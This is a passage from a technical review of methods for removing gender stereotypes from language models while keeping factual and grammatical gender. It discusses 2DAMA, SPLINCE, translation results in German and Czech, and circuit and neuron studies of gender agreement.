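If the covariance with factual gender was (0, 1) before the edit, it is (0.5, 1) afterwards, so factual gender now appears in the first coordinate, where it was absent. Both conditions can hold here, so they don't guarantee the result. The right angle has to exist after whitening, which means the best linear guess of a word's stereotype must be uncorrelated with the best linear guess of its factual gender.

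That is a demanding requirement for a trained model, and Limisiewicz and colleagues don't impose it. They consider even their own conditions unrealistic, because training text often doesn't clearly separate fact from stereotype. In practice, 2DAMA gives up the guarantee and sorts dimensions one at a time.

### The threshold

The sorting starts by placing the two whitened covariance matrices side by side. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into independent parts, splits them into dimensions at right angles. Each dimension has some covariance with the stereotype and some with factual gender. A threshold *t* then decides its fate. 2DAMA keeps a dimension if

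stereotype covariance < t × factual covariance

and deletes it otherwise. An invented layer with three dimensions shows the effect. The percentages are shares of all the stereotype or factual covariance in the layer.

| Dimension | Stereotype | Factual gender | With t = 0.05 | With t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | keep | keep |
| 2 | 39% | 40% | delete | keep |
| 3 | 60% | 10% | delete | delete |
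| Stereotype erased | | | 99% | 60% |
| Factual gender erased | | | 50% | 10% |

The second dimension is the problem because it carries about as much stereotype as factual gender, and the rule can only keep it or delete it whole. A low threshold favors removing the stereotype, and a high one favors protecting factual gender.

The paper's text states the rule in reverse. In both the preprint and the published version, the rule is to delete dimensions whose correlation with factual gender is *t* times higher than with bias. With *t* at 1, that would delete the first two dimensions in the example and keep the third, which is the most stereotyped. A figure caption in the same paper gives the rule as described here, and the measurements support the caption. In the edited layers of Llama 2 13B, the remaining dimensions held between 0.4% and 1.1% of the stereotype covariance and between 31% and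 46% of the factual covariance. The stereotype share divided by the factual share is below 0.05 in every layer, as it should be with *t* set to 0.05.

### English

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited 12 layers of Llama 2 13B, starting about two thirds of the way up. In each layer, 2DAMA deleted between 304 and 782 dimensions and kept between 12 and 22. This erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. More than half of the factual signal was therefore in dimensions that carried too much of the stereotype to keep, which shows considerable geometric entanglement between the two.

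They also conclude that factual gender occupies a few dimensions with high covariance, while the stereotype is spread thinly over many. The prompts may exaggerate this contrast. A few dozen factual words in 11 templates can't vary in as many ways as 219 professions, so their covariance would occupy fewer dimensions even if the model stored both signals the same way.

The edits affected predictions much less than one would expect from the layer figures. The table gives the share of each coefficient that three versions of the edit removed, calculated from the published values for professions not used in the edits. "DAMA with LEACE" has no protection for factual gender.

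| Model | Edit | Stereotype coefficient removed | Factual coefficient removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | DAMA | 38% | 34% |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 50% | 45% |
| | 2DAMA | 45% | 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | DAMA | 59% | 50% |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 60% | 51% |
| | 2DAMA | 51% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA | 74% | 73% |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 68% | 53% |
| | 2DAMA | 47% | 37% |

In Llama 2 13B, erasing 99% of the stereotype covariance in each edited layer only halved the stereotype in the output. The edit leaves the attention heads and the other layers unchanged, and they can still pass the association on. LEACE's guarantee also covers only linear predictors on the prompts used to fit it, while the test used new professions and a nonlinear model.

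Limisiewicz and colleagues say that 2DAMA preserves factual gender to a significant extent but leaves slightly more bias. The 13B results support this. Compared with the unprotected LEACE edit, 2DAMA retained 15 percentage points more of the factual coefficient and 9 more of the stereotype coefficient. But in Llama 2 7B it retained about 5 points more of each, and in Llama 3 it retained 16 points more of factual gender and 21 more of stereotype. In those two models, 2DAMA looks more like a weaker edit than a more selective one. Testing this would require weakening the unprotected edit until it removed only as much stereotype as 2DAMA, then comparing how much factual gender each edit preserved.

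A lower factual coefficient (*a_f*) doesn't necessarily lead to the wrong pronoun. "King" and "queen" roughly correspond to factual scores of 1 and −1 with no stereotype. In Llama 2 13B, *a_f* fell from 0.322 to 0.206 and *b*, the masculine default, fell from 0.097 to 0.023. The fitted preference for "she" after "queen" went from 0.225 to 0.183, while the preference for "he" after "king" went from 0.419 to 0.229. Both words keep the right pronoun, and "queen" loses little because the smaller masculine default offsets most of the drop in *a_f*. The linear fit is only rough, though, and in the earlier DAMA study it explained about half of the variation in unedited models.

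On WinoBias, an English test in which the model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, the edit that protects factual gender reduced bias about as much as the unprotected LEACE edit. With protection, the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences fell from 33.6 to 22.9 points in Llama 2 7B, from 35.0 to 27.0 in Llama 2 13B and from 36.8 to 18.7 in Llama 3. General ability held up fairly well. Perplexity rose from 21.3 to 23.7 in the 7B model and hardly changed in the 13B model, and scores on two sets of science questions dropped by 0.5 to 3.6 points across the three models.

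### German and Czech

For translation, Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R 13B, a version of Llama 2 with further training as a translator. Each new prompt is a translation request that ends just before the first word that would reveal gender. For "The salesperson is not working today", the German translation begins with *Der* or *Die*. Czech has no articles, so its prompts end before the demonstrative *ten* or *ta* ("that") or before a past-tense verb. For example, *Před dvěma lety jsem* ("two years ago I") continues with *byl* for a man and *byla* for a woman.

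These prompts target words that grammatical agreement controls, and in German those words are ambiguous. *Der* is the masculine answer in five of the eleven templates, where the profession is the subject or follows "is". In three others it is the feminine answer, because the sentence requires another case, as in *Ich antwortete der*, "I answered the". An edit that only made *der* less likely would push five templates towards women and three towards men. The method has to detect a gender signal that doesn't depend on one word form, and the paper doesn't examine whether it does.

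The main test is WinoMT, where ΔS measures stereotyping and ΔG measures the advantage of men over women. The COMET and chrF scores come from translating a separate set of English texts.

| Language | Edit | ΔS | ΔG | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | none | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 | 58.1 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 | 55.4 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 | 54.8 |
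| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 | 55.4 |
| Czech | none | 26.3 | 2.1 | 89.7 | 53.8 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 21.6 | 17.7 | 88.6 | 50.1 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 88.5 | 49.9 |
| | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 88.8 | 50.4 |

The best result was for German with the low threshold, where the stereotype gap shrank by a quarter and the balance between men and women stayed as it was. The size of the gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives a ΔS of 14.4 for what appears to be the same edit, with the same ΔG. The higher threshold brought ΔG to −10.1, so the model did better on women than on men. A gap of ten points in either direction is an imbalance, although the paper marks lower values of ΔG as better.

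In Czech, the low threshold lowered ΔS from 26.3 to 18.0 but raised ΔG from 2.1 to 14.6. A shift towards the masculine can produce this combination, as in the invented system that always chose the masculine. It is hard to say how much of the Czech improvement came from such a shift, because the paper gives no accuracy figures for translation. The higher threshold limited the rise in ΔG to 7.2 but kept less than half of the improvement in ΔS. Neither setting removed most of the stereotype, and both made the model treat men and women less equally.

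The Czech results look better on BUG, a test made of naturally occurring sentences. The low threshold reduced ΔS from 11.7 to 4.5 on this test, while ΔG rose only from 9.2 to 11.0. The shift towards the masculine may therefore be partly due to WinoMT's artificial sentences. In German, both gaps narrowed on BUG, ΔS from 7.8 to 4.4 and ΔG from 32.5 to 27.8.

Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute the difference between the languages to better German prompts. Differences in the stereotypes themselves could also explain it. The professions come from a list that annotators scored in English, and in the preprint Limisiewicz and colleagues note that in many Slavic and Baltic languages, "doctor" is less associated with men, or is even associated with women. In 2021, women made up more than 70% of doctors in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia, but 36% in the United States. An edit or test based on English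 stereotypes could miss associations a model learned from Czech text.

### What the protection leaves out

2DAMA protects the step from a gendered English noun to a gendered German or Czech word, as when "the queen" leads to *die* or *ta*. Ordinary agreement also requires words to match a noun earlier in the same language. Once a Czech sentence contains the feminine noun *kniha*, "book", a later adjective or past-tense verb has to match it. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose beginnings that don't reveal the person's gender, so the word to be predicted never has to agree with a German or Czech noun already in the text. A few beginnings do contain an inanimate noun, such as *Das Gehalt*, "the salary", but the next word agrees with the person instead. If the model uses the same dimensions for *kniha* as for "queen", the protection may cover both. If *kniha* relies on some of the several hundred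 dimensions that 2DAMA deletes in a layer, agreement could suffer. This wouldn't show up in WinoMT or BUG scores, which measure only the gender of profession words.

Word order probably prevents some errors in German. When the edit changes the model's choice from *der* to *die*, the model writes the profession next and can choose the feminine noun to match. In Czech, past-tense verbs often come after their subject, so the model has to carry the noun's gender forward through the edited layers.

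The translation scores suggest that the edit may have done some damage. With the low threshold, the model lost 1.6 COMET points and 3.3 chrF points when translating from English into German, and 1.2 and 3.9 points into Czech. When translating into English, it lost 0.1 COMET points and at most 0.5 chrF points. Almost all of the loss is therefore in text in the languages with grammatical gender. Wrong gender endings would produce this pattern, and many of them would lower the chrF score. But the edit was also fitted to prompts that ask for German or Czech, so it may have disturbed those languages in ways unrelated to gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that reference translations may mention men more often than women and so favour a biased model.

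Raising the threshold to *t* = 1 spares more factual gender, yet German recovered only 0.6 of the 3.3 chrF points it had lost, and Czech 0.5 of 3.9. So most of the loss comes from something the factual prompts don't protect, which might be the gender of inanimate nouns, vocabulary, or word order. Scoring the edited model on pairs like *nová kniha* and *nový kniha* ("new book", the second ungrammatical) would show whether agreement is part of the loss.

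### Erasers that must preserve a second signal

2DAMA's trade-off comes partly from its all-or-nothing choice about each dimension, which other erasure methods avoid. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) estimate the unwanted concept and the useful one together, as two orthogonal subspaces, and remove only the first. Estimating both at once makes it less likely that the subspace for one concept will capture part of the other. But because the subspaces must be orthogonal, any overlap between stereotype and factual gender in the model has to be assigned to one or the other, as it was when Zhou and colleagues subtracted the grammatical direction from the semantic one in word vectors.

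SPLINCE drops the requirement of a right angle. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, require an edit to meet two conditions at once:

P c_b = 0 and P c_f = c_f

Here c_b is the covariance of the model's vectors with the stereotype, and c_f is their covariance with the signal to protect. Of all the linear edits that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the vectors least, and Holstege and colleagues prove that this minimal edit is unique. It matches LEACE's edit only if the two signals are orthogonal after whitening, which is the condition 2DAMA's theorem needed.

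In the earlier example with two numbers, LEACE turned (x₁, x₂) into (x₂/2, x₂), which moved some factual gender into the first coordinate. SPLINCE turns the same vector into (0, x₂). The covariance with the stereotype is zero, and the covariance with factual gender stays at (0, 1). SPLINCE changes the vectors more, with an average squared change of 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

Both edited vectors contain the same information, since either can be computed from x₂, and a new linear classifier could do equally well on both. SPLINCE's advantage is that it keeps the protected signal in the direction later layers already use, which matters when those layers keep their old weights. Preserving only the signal's strength therefore isn't enough. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) makes this distinction formally. An edit that keeps the length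 of c_f may still change its direction, so keeping the length is a weaker requirement than SPLINCE's. If an edit turned c_f from (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 1), its length would still be 1, but a layer that projects onto the old direction would get only 0.8 instead of 1.

Unlike 2DAMA, SPLINCE needs no threshold. It can erase all of the stereotype covariance and preserve all of the factual covariance, provided that no direction belongs to both. When the two signals lie in nearly the same direction, SPLINCE distorts other words, while 2DAMA leaves some of the stereotype in place or removes some factual gender.

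Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on Llama models with the same contrast between stereotype and factual gender. They also tested it on two English benchmarks, WinoBias and Bias in Bios, the latter of which asks for a person's profession from a short biography. SPLINCE damaged the useful signal less than earlier erasure methods, but it sometimes failed when they applied it to a model's middle layers. They mention grammatical gender as a possible use but report no experiment on it. To protect Spanish gender agreement, the edit would need sentences about *la mesa* as well as *la reina*. 2DAMA could use the same sentences in place of its factual prompts.

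## How do language models carry out gender agreement?

SPLINCE and 2DAMA protect a signal that a researcher defines with example sentences. To protect agreement this way, the researcher needs some idea of how a model produces it. The model may have a single internal gender variable, which a noun such as *mesa*, "table", sets to feminine and which determines the forms of the article, adjective and participle. Or it may have memorised many separate pairings, such as *mesa* with *la* and *mesa* with *vieja*, "old".

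An edit aimed at stereotypes would have different side effects in each case. Suppose an edit makes a Spanish model translate "nurse" as *enfermero* more often. If the model uses a shared gender variable, *enfermero* sets it to masculine, and *el* and *cansado* ("tired") follow. If the model relies on memorised pairings, *enfermero* needs to have appeared with each of these words in training. Debiasing would shift the model towards nouns whose pairings it has learned least well, so agreement errors could increase even if the edit didn't change any of the pairings.

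If "nurse" and *mesa* ("table") both act on the same gender variable, deleting that variable removes the stereotype but also breaks agreement for *mesa*. The edit would have to weaken the effect of "nurse" on the variable without changing the variable itself. If the model has instead memorised pairings, deleting one variable would not break them all, but protecting them would require examples of a great many nouns.

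### Number agreement

Number agreement (singular or plural) shows what a shared variable can look like. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Gemma 2B on English sentences such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager has" and Spanish ones such as *El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante era*, "the engineer who helped the singer was". They ran the model on a plural version of each sentence, copied in activations from the singular version one component at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the model's prediction towards a singular verb.

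In both English and Spanish, one attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects lie at opposite ends of a single direction. A neuron in the same layer responds to that direction, making "are" and "were" more likely when its value is positive and "is" and "was" more likely when it is negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction from 50 English sentences and used it to steer the head's output in Spanish. Adding it made plural verbs more likely than singular ones after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's other top predictions mostly stayed the same.

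Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced most of English number agreement in Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. These components changed during training, although the model's accuracy stayed high. Two heads carried the subject's number early in training, and a different head did so later. An edit fitted to one version of a model may therefore act on the wrong components after further training.

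Number is an easier case than gender. It usually reflects a noun's meaning (one or more than one), whereas a model has to learn the gender of most nouns from their form or noun by noun. Number also carries no comparable social stereotype, so a researcher can reverse a number direction without worrying that it also encodes an assumption about, for example, engineers.

Models have a similar direction for the gender of people's names. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* used sentences such as "Mary lied because", where the next word should be "she". The method trains a direction *a* of length 1 and swaps the reading along it between two sentences:

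b' = b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here *b* is the activation for the sentence about Mary, and *s* is the activation for the same sentence about James. In four multilingual models, the swap moved the prediction towards "he". A direction trained in one language also worked in others, including Italian, French, Russian and Bulgarian. It worked better between similar languages. The direction had significantly less effect on other constructions, such as number agreement. But a name like Mary indicates a person's gender, so the result may not extend to nouns like *mesa*.

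### Spanish nouns for people

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), Amini, Pimentel and colleagues looked for gender directions in ordinary Spanish sentences. They turned *el programador talentoso*, "the talented programmer", into *la programadora talentosa*, changing every word that had to agree, and compared the vectors of the two versions. In a Spanish GPT-2 model, one or two directions accounted for more than half of the variation due to gender. In BERT and RoBERTa models, the first direction accounted for about 20%.

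They then tested whether adding the average difference to a vector had the same effect as rewriting the sentence. In RoBERTa, this closed 86% of the gap between the two versions' predictions for articles, 61% for adjectives and 59% for the nouns themselves. The fact that one shift works across so many sentences suggests that the model relies more on a shared variable for gender than on a list of pairings.

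The shift differed by part of speech, however. In BERT, the cosine between the shifts for nouns and adjectives was 0.86, but between nouns and articles it was only 0.58. By the earlier formula, deleting the noun direction at every position would leave adjectives with 1 − 0.86², or 26%, of their gender reading, and articles with 66%. Such an edit could produce *la programadora talentoso*, where the article is right but the adjective is wrong, and a test that checked only articles would miss the error.

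Amini and colleagues couldn't include nouns for objects because these have no counterpart of the other gender. In the nouns they used, grammatical and factual gender change together, and the change also affected stereotypes. When the masculine and feminine forms of each adjective were counted together, RoBERTa gave "beautiful" a higher probability with feminine nouns and "rational" a higher probability with masculine ones. A direction estimated from pairs of these nouns may therefore combine agreement, factual gender and stereotype.

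### French: new nouns and single neurons

Teaching a model a new noun is a more direct test of memorisation, because the model can't have memorised any words that go with it. In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) taught new nouns to two small French models, a transformer (the design behind current language models) and an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward). They created each new noun by averaging the vectors of two known nouns, such as the feminine *bague*, "ring", and the masculine *bracelet*.

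The models then received one small training update on sentences that revealed the new noun's gender, such as *j'ai vu la* ("I saw the") followed by the noun. The update could change only the word vectors. The test used a different kind of agreement, such as the choice between *vert* and *verte* ("green") after the noun.

After one example with an article, the LSTM chose the right adjective 96.5% of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. The transformer learned more slowly, reaching 98.0% for masculine nouns and 88.6% for feminine ones after five examples. Learning also carried over from adjectives to the relative pronouns *lequel* and *laquelle* ("which"). On these pronouns, the LSTM was about 95% accurate for masculine nouns and 94% for feminine ones after one example.

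The models had never seen the new noun with an adjective, so memorised pairings can't explain these results. But the noun's vector started halfway between those of two real nouns, and an update that moved it towards *bague* ("ring") may have led the model to use the adjective forms that usually follow *bague*. Sukumaran and colleagues also doubt that the models have a fully abstract gender category. The transformer's updates changed the vector of the masculine article *le* even when *le* was not in the learning sentences, so the transformer may group words by how often they occur together.

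The new nouns used to measure the masculine advantage after article examples include objects such as *bague* and *bracelet*, which involve no job or person to stereotype. A model can therefore lean towards masculine forms for grammatical reasons alone, which supports scoring the masculine default separately from stereotype. The 25 French speakers who did a similar task also leaned towards the masculine, and with relative pronouns their accuracy on feminine nouns was close to chance.

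In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight French LSTMs with 1,300 units each and ablated the units one at a time to find those responsible for gender agreement. One test sentence was *la robe avec le sac est bleue* ("the dress with the bag is blue"), in which the adjective must match the feminine *robe* and not the nearer masculine *sac*. Each model had between one and five critical units. Ablating one of them could lower accuracy by more than 40% when another noun came between the subject and the adjective.

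The same units mattered for adjectives and participles, as we would expect if both relied on a shared variable. Some units worked only with singular nouns or only with plural ones, so gender and number were partly mixed. In one model, unit 870 worked with plural nouns, while unit 1098 worked with both singular and plural. Another critical unit seemed to track sentence structure, so ablating it damaged gender agreement even though the unit doesn't encode gender.

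Feminine agreement declined far more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues think that the network writes masculine forms by default and needs an active signal only for feminine ones. If larger models work the same way, an edit that weakens the gender signal would leave *el libro viejo*, "the old book", correct but might turn *la mesa vieja* into *la mesa viejo*. Tests should report masculine and feminine nouns separately, because an average could show a moderate loss when the model had lost most feminine agreement and almost no masculine agreement.

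### German articles

German is a good language for distinguishing grammatical rules from associations with particular words, because one article can have several grammatical roles.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

As in the 2DAMA prompts, case determines whether *der* is masculine or feminine. Changing masculine *der* to *die* need not affect feminine *der* if a model follows the grammar, but it may affect every use of *der* if the model relies on the words themselves.

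*Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026) tested this with GRADIEND, a method that learns how to change a model's weights. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) introduced the method for debiasing English models, using sentences in which a name determines whether the next pronoun is "he" or "she". The German version trains a separate weight update for each change of article, such as from masculine *der* to feminine *die* in the nominative.

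The method blanks out an article and computes two gradients. A gradient has one number for each weight in the model, which shows how a small change to that weight would affect the model's error on a given answer. One gradient, g₊, is for the correct article, and the other, g₋, is for the alternative. A small network compresses g₋ into a single number *h* between −1 and 1, then uses *h* to predict the difference between the gradients:

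h = tanh(w·g₋ + b)

h·d + c ≈ g₊ − g₋

The network learns *w*, *b*, *d* and *c*. Switching *der* to *die* and switching *die* to *der* give values of *h* near opposite ends of its scale. To edit the language model, Drechsel and colleagues set *h* to 1 or −1 and add a multiple of h·d + c to the model's weights.

Training also includes "do-not-change" pairs from the other ten combinations of gender and case. In these pairs, the alternative article is the same as the correct one, so the difference between the two gradients is zero. The network should therefore set *h* near zero and output no update.

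The updates still affected other combinations. One update for GermanBERT came from changing the feminine genitive *der* to the feminine accusative *die*. It raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points in the genitive, as intended, but also by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and by 0.66 points before masculine nominative nouns, where *die* has the wrong gender. In control sentences without articles, the increase was 0.18 points. These shifts are small because Drechsel and colleagues used only updates that preserved at least 99% of the model's general prediction score.

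They also compared the 1,000 weights that each update changed most. When two updates switched the same pair of articles in different grammatical settings, the highest overlap for each pair was between 75% and 90%, averaged over models. Updates that involved different articles shared 39% of these weights. Even 39% is high, since two random sets of 1,000 weights from a model with 100 million would rarely share any. Some weights therefore seem to affect articles in general, while others seem to affect particular articles.

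Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models choose articles at least partly from memorised associations, not purely by rule. The spillover is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the training never penalises *d* for altering feminine *der*. The do-not-change pairs only teach the small network to recognise when *h* should be zero, but the final edit fixes *h* at 1 or −1 and changes the same weights for every sentence.

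A model could also determine gender and case by an abstract rule, then produce the word *der* using weights shared by all uses of that word. An update to those weights would affect every use of *der*, and updates for the same pair of articles would overlap. The German results are therefore good evidence that some weights are specific to words, but they don't rule out a gender variable earlier in the computation.

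The study covered four German models and two multilingual ones, with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters. LLaMA, the largest, showed less spillover, which might mean that larger models memorise less. But it also differed in other ways, including a special classifier that let it use the words after the blank. The gender and case labels were assigned automatically, which adds some noise, and a manual check found 82% of them correct.

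German pronouns also show how much agreement depends on familiar forms. *GRUFF* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement for traditional pronouns but almost none for new gender-neutral ones such as *xier*, unless the pronoun has already appeared in the context. The models could still have a gender variable, but one with values only for masculine, feminine and neuter, and none for a class they have rarely seen.

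### Do different kinds of agreement share units?

If agreement uses a shared variable, articles, adjectives and verbs should rely on some of the same components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The test used 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 kinds of English grammatical contrast.

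A unit here is one coordinate of a layer's output. For each unit, they recorded the size of its activation at the end of every sentence, ignoring the sign, and compared the two kinds of sentence:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The *m* values are average activation sizes for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the *s*² values are variances and the *n* values are numbers of sentences. The selected units were the 1% with the highest *t* for each contrast. Two random selections of that size would share 1% of their units. The table shows how much the selected units overlapped. The English figures are averages over the seven models, and the Russian ones come from Gemma 3 4B alone.

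| Kind of agreement | Overlap within the same kind | Overlap with other kinds of agreement | Overlap with other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| English determiner and noun | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| English subject and verb | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| English pronoun and antecedent | 23% | 15% | 6% |
| Russian noun phrase | 39% | 26% | 19% |
| Russian subject and predicate | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Russian pronoun and antecedent | 46% | 26% | 17% |

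In English, different kinds of agreement shared two to four times as many units with one another as with other grammar. The difference was smaller in Russian, so an edit that spared agreement units there might be harder to separate from one that spared grammar as a whole. In Chinese, also tested in Gemma, different kinds of agreement shared at most 2.5% of their units. But Chinese agreement involves quite different relations, such as matching a noun with the right counting word.

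A control experiment also weakens the English result. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs so that the sentences changed in meaning but stayed grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected wording in general.

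Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the units matter by zeroing them and measuring accuracy on new English sentences. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points across all 67 contrasts, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average fall ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. They tested each contrast by zeroing its own units, so the results show that the units matter for their own contrast. They don't show whether zeroing subject–verb units would also reduce accuracy on articles, as we would expect if they shared a variable.

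The English contrasts mainly concern number, while the Russian ones include gender but combine it with number, person or case. A comparison of 57 languages found that syntactically similar languages shared more units, but it covered only number agreement between subjects and verbs.

### Where could a stereotype edit act?

The French and German results are compatible if models represent a noun's gender in a form shared across several words, then produce each word with weights specific to that word. Agreement with the new French nouns would depend on the shared representation, and the spillover between uses of *der* would come from the word-specific weights. No study has tested both in one model, and the differences between the results could instead come from the languages or the networks. The French models were small, and most of the German ones predict a missing word from the text on both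 sides of it, whereas a chatbot writes from left to right.

If models have both parts, an edit to the shared part could disrupt agreement in both adjectives and participles, and feminine nouns might be affected most. An edit to the weights that produce *la* could affect *la mesa* as well as *la enfermera*. It would be safer to edit the earlier step, where "nurse" makes the feminine more likely. None of these studies of agreement locates that step or edits a stereotype. Editing that step would also require distinguishing a stereotype from a legitimate gender cue, because "nurse" and "she" may influence the choice through the same neurons or attention heads.

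## Do stereotypes and factual gender run through the same neurons and attention heads?

If a model uses the same components to write "she" after "the nurse" and after "the queen", switching them off would weaken both the stereotype and the meaning of "queen". Veloso and Schütze found that, in English, stereotypes and factual gender share most of their neurons. Manna and colleagues switched off attention heads during translation into Italian, French and Spanish, and their results suggest that a stereotype and a pronoun can affect the output through partly different components.

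### Circuits for facts and stereotypes

Each prompt in Veloso and Schütze's benchmark GKnow pairs a subject with a gendered word for the model to predict. In "The sister is nice, isn't", the next word should be "she" because of what "sister" means. In "The nurse is nice, isn't", only a stereotype favors "she". Other subjects are names, pronouns, explicit mentions of gender ("the woman") and stereotyped traits ("the nurturing person"). Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts. Their main experiments cover two kinds of answer, pronouns and words such as "female".

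They first looked for circuits. A circuit is the part of a model that carries out one task. It consists of components (attention heads and feed-forward layers) and the connections, or edges, that pass one component's output to another. A model of this size has over a million edges, too many to remove one at a time, so they estimated each edge's importance from two versions of a prompt. In the altered version, a word for the other gender replaces the subject. The score for the edge from component *u* to component *v* is

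score = (z'ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(z' + (k/m)(z − z')) / ∂zᵥ

The first factor is the change in *u*'s output between the original prompt (z) and the altered one (z'). The second is how much the model's error *L* changes per unit change in *v*'s input, averaged over m = 5 blends of the two prompts. If *u*'s output changes by 2 and the error changes by 0.3 per unit, the edge scores 0.6. An edge scores near zero if its signal is the same for both prompts, or if the signal doesn't affect the answer.

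Veloso and Schütze then kept the highest-scoring edges, adding 10,000 at a time, until the circuit alone reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance, a percentage they call faithfulness. For predicting words such as "female" in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for stereotyped subjects and the circuit for nouns like "sister" shared 84% of their combined components and 42% of their combined edges. Two random sets that each held 7% of the model's edges would share less than 4% of their combined edges.

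The circuits could also do each other's tasks, though not equally well. In Llama, the circuit for predicting pronouns from stereotypes recovered 87% to 97% of performance on factual pronoun prompts, while the factual circuits recovered only 55% to 75% on the stereotyped ones. Predicting pronouns from stereotypes may therefore use most of the factual circuit plus some extra components, which would be a good target for an edit. But the stereotype circuit may also just be larger, which would help it on every task. The difference was smaller in Olmo-7B, at 98% to 100% in one direction and 84% to 91% in the other.

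The way the prompts were altered probably exaggerates the overlap. Stereotyped subjects such as "nurse" were replaced with a word that is male by definition, such as "man", not with a stereotypically male job. The scores reflect the difference between the two words, so edges that carry the factual gender of "man" can enter the stereotype circuit. Comparing "nurse" with "engineer" would avoid this.

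### Switching off 50 neurons

The neuron experiments don't have this problem, because they use only the original prompts. Veloso and Schütze scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by raising its value from zero to its usual level in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the probability of the expected answer:

attribution = (w/m) Σₖ ∂P((k/m)w) / ∂w

Here *w* is the neuron's usual value, *P* is the probability of the expected answer and *m* is 20. When the answer was a word such as "female", the 100 highest-scoring neurons for stereotyped subjects and the 100 highest-scoring for nouns like "sister" shared 57 neurons in Llama and 76 in Olmo. When the answer was a pronoun, they shared 70 in Llama and 84 in Olmo.

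At least in Llama, the neurons involved depended more on whether the answer was a pronoun or a word like "female" than on whether the gender was factual or stereotyped. For stereotyped subjects, the lists for these two kinds of answer shared only 9 neurons. Many of the listed neurons seem to help produce particular words. One in Olmo's last layer affects the probabilities of "she", "her" and "woman", and is important for pronouns after both factual and stereotyped subjects. A neuron near the end of Llama is linked to "his" and also to Dutch *zijn* and Czech *jeho*, which can both mean "his", so ablating it to change the model's English could also change its Czech.

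Veloso and Schütze then set the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers to zero. The first six rows of the table show average probabilities in percent. The last two rows show the gap between the most likely masculine and feminine words on sentences from DiFair, another benchmark.

| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Olmo before | Olmo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype prompts: stereotyped answer | 67.7 | 47.0 | 63.7 | 56.3 |
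| Stereotype prompts: other gender | 28.9 | 23.8 | 26.6 | 31.1 |
| Stereotype prompts: neutral answer | 3.4 | 29.2 | 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Factual prompts: correct answer | 91.5 | 79.9 | 90.1 | 82.8 |
| Factual prompts: other gender | 7.2 | 12.4 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Factual prompts: neutral answer | 1.3 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| DiFair gap, no gender cue | 6.5 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| DiFair gap, with a gender cue | 45.6 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 26.7 |

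The ablation weakened both stereotyped and factual gender answers. In Llama, the DiFair gap fell by two thirds both on sentences with no gender cue, where a smaller gap is better, and on sentences with a cue, where it is worse. Zeroing 50 random neurons changed the probabilities on GKnow prompts by at most 0.02 points, so the effect came from the particular neurons ablated.

Much of the apparent debiasing in Llama came from neutral answers such as "they" and "person". Among masculine and feminine answers alone, the stereotyped answer's share fell only from 70% to 66%, while the correct answer's share on factual prompts fell more, from 93% to 87%. (These shares are approximate because they use average probabilities.) Spanish articles have no standard neutral form that could gain the lost probability. If the ablation worked the same way in Spanish, it would therefore barely change the choice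 between *el enfermero* and *la enfermera*, "the nurse", but would make the incorrect *el reina*, "the queen", more likely.

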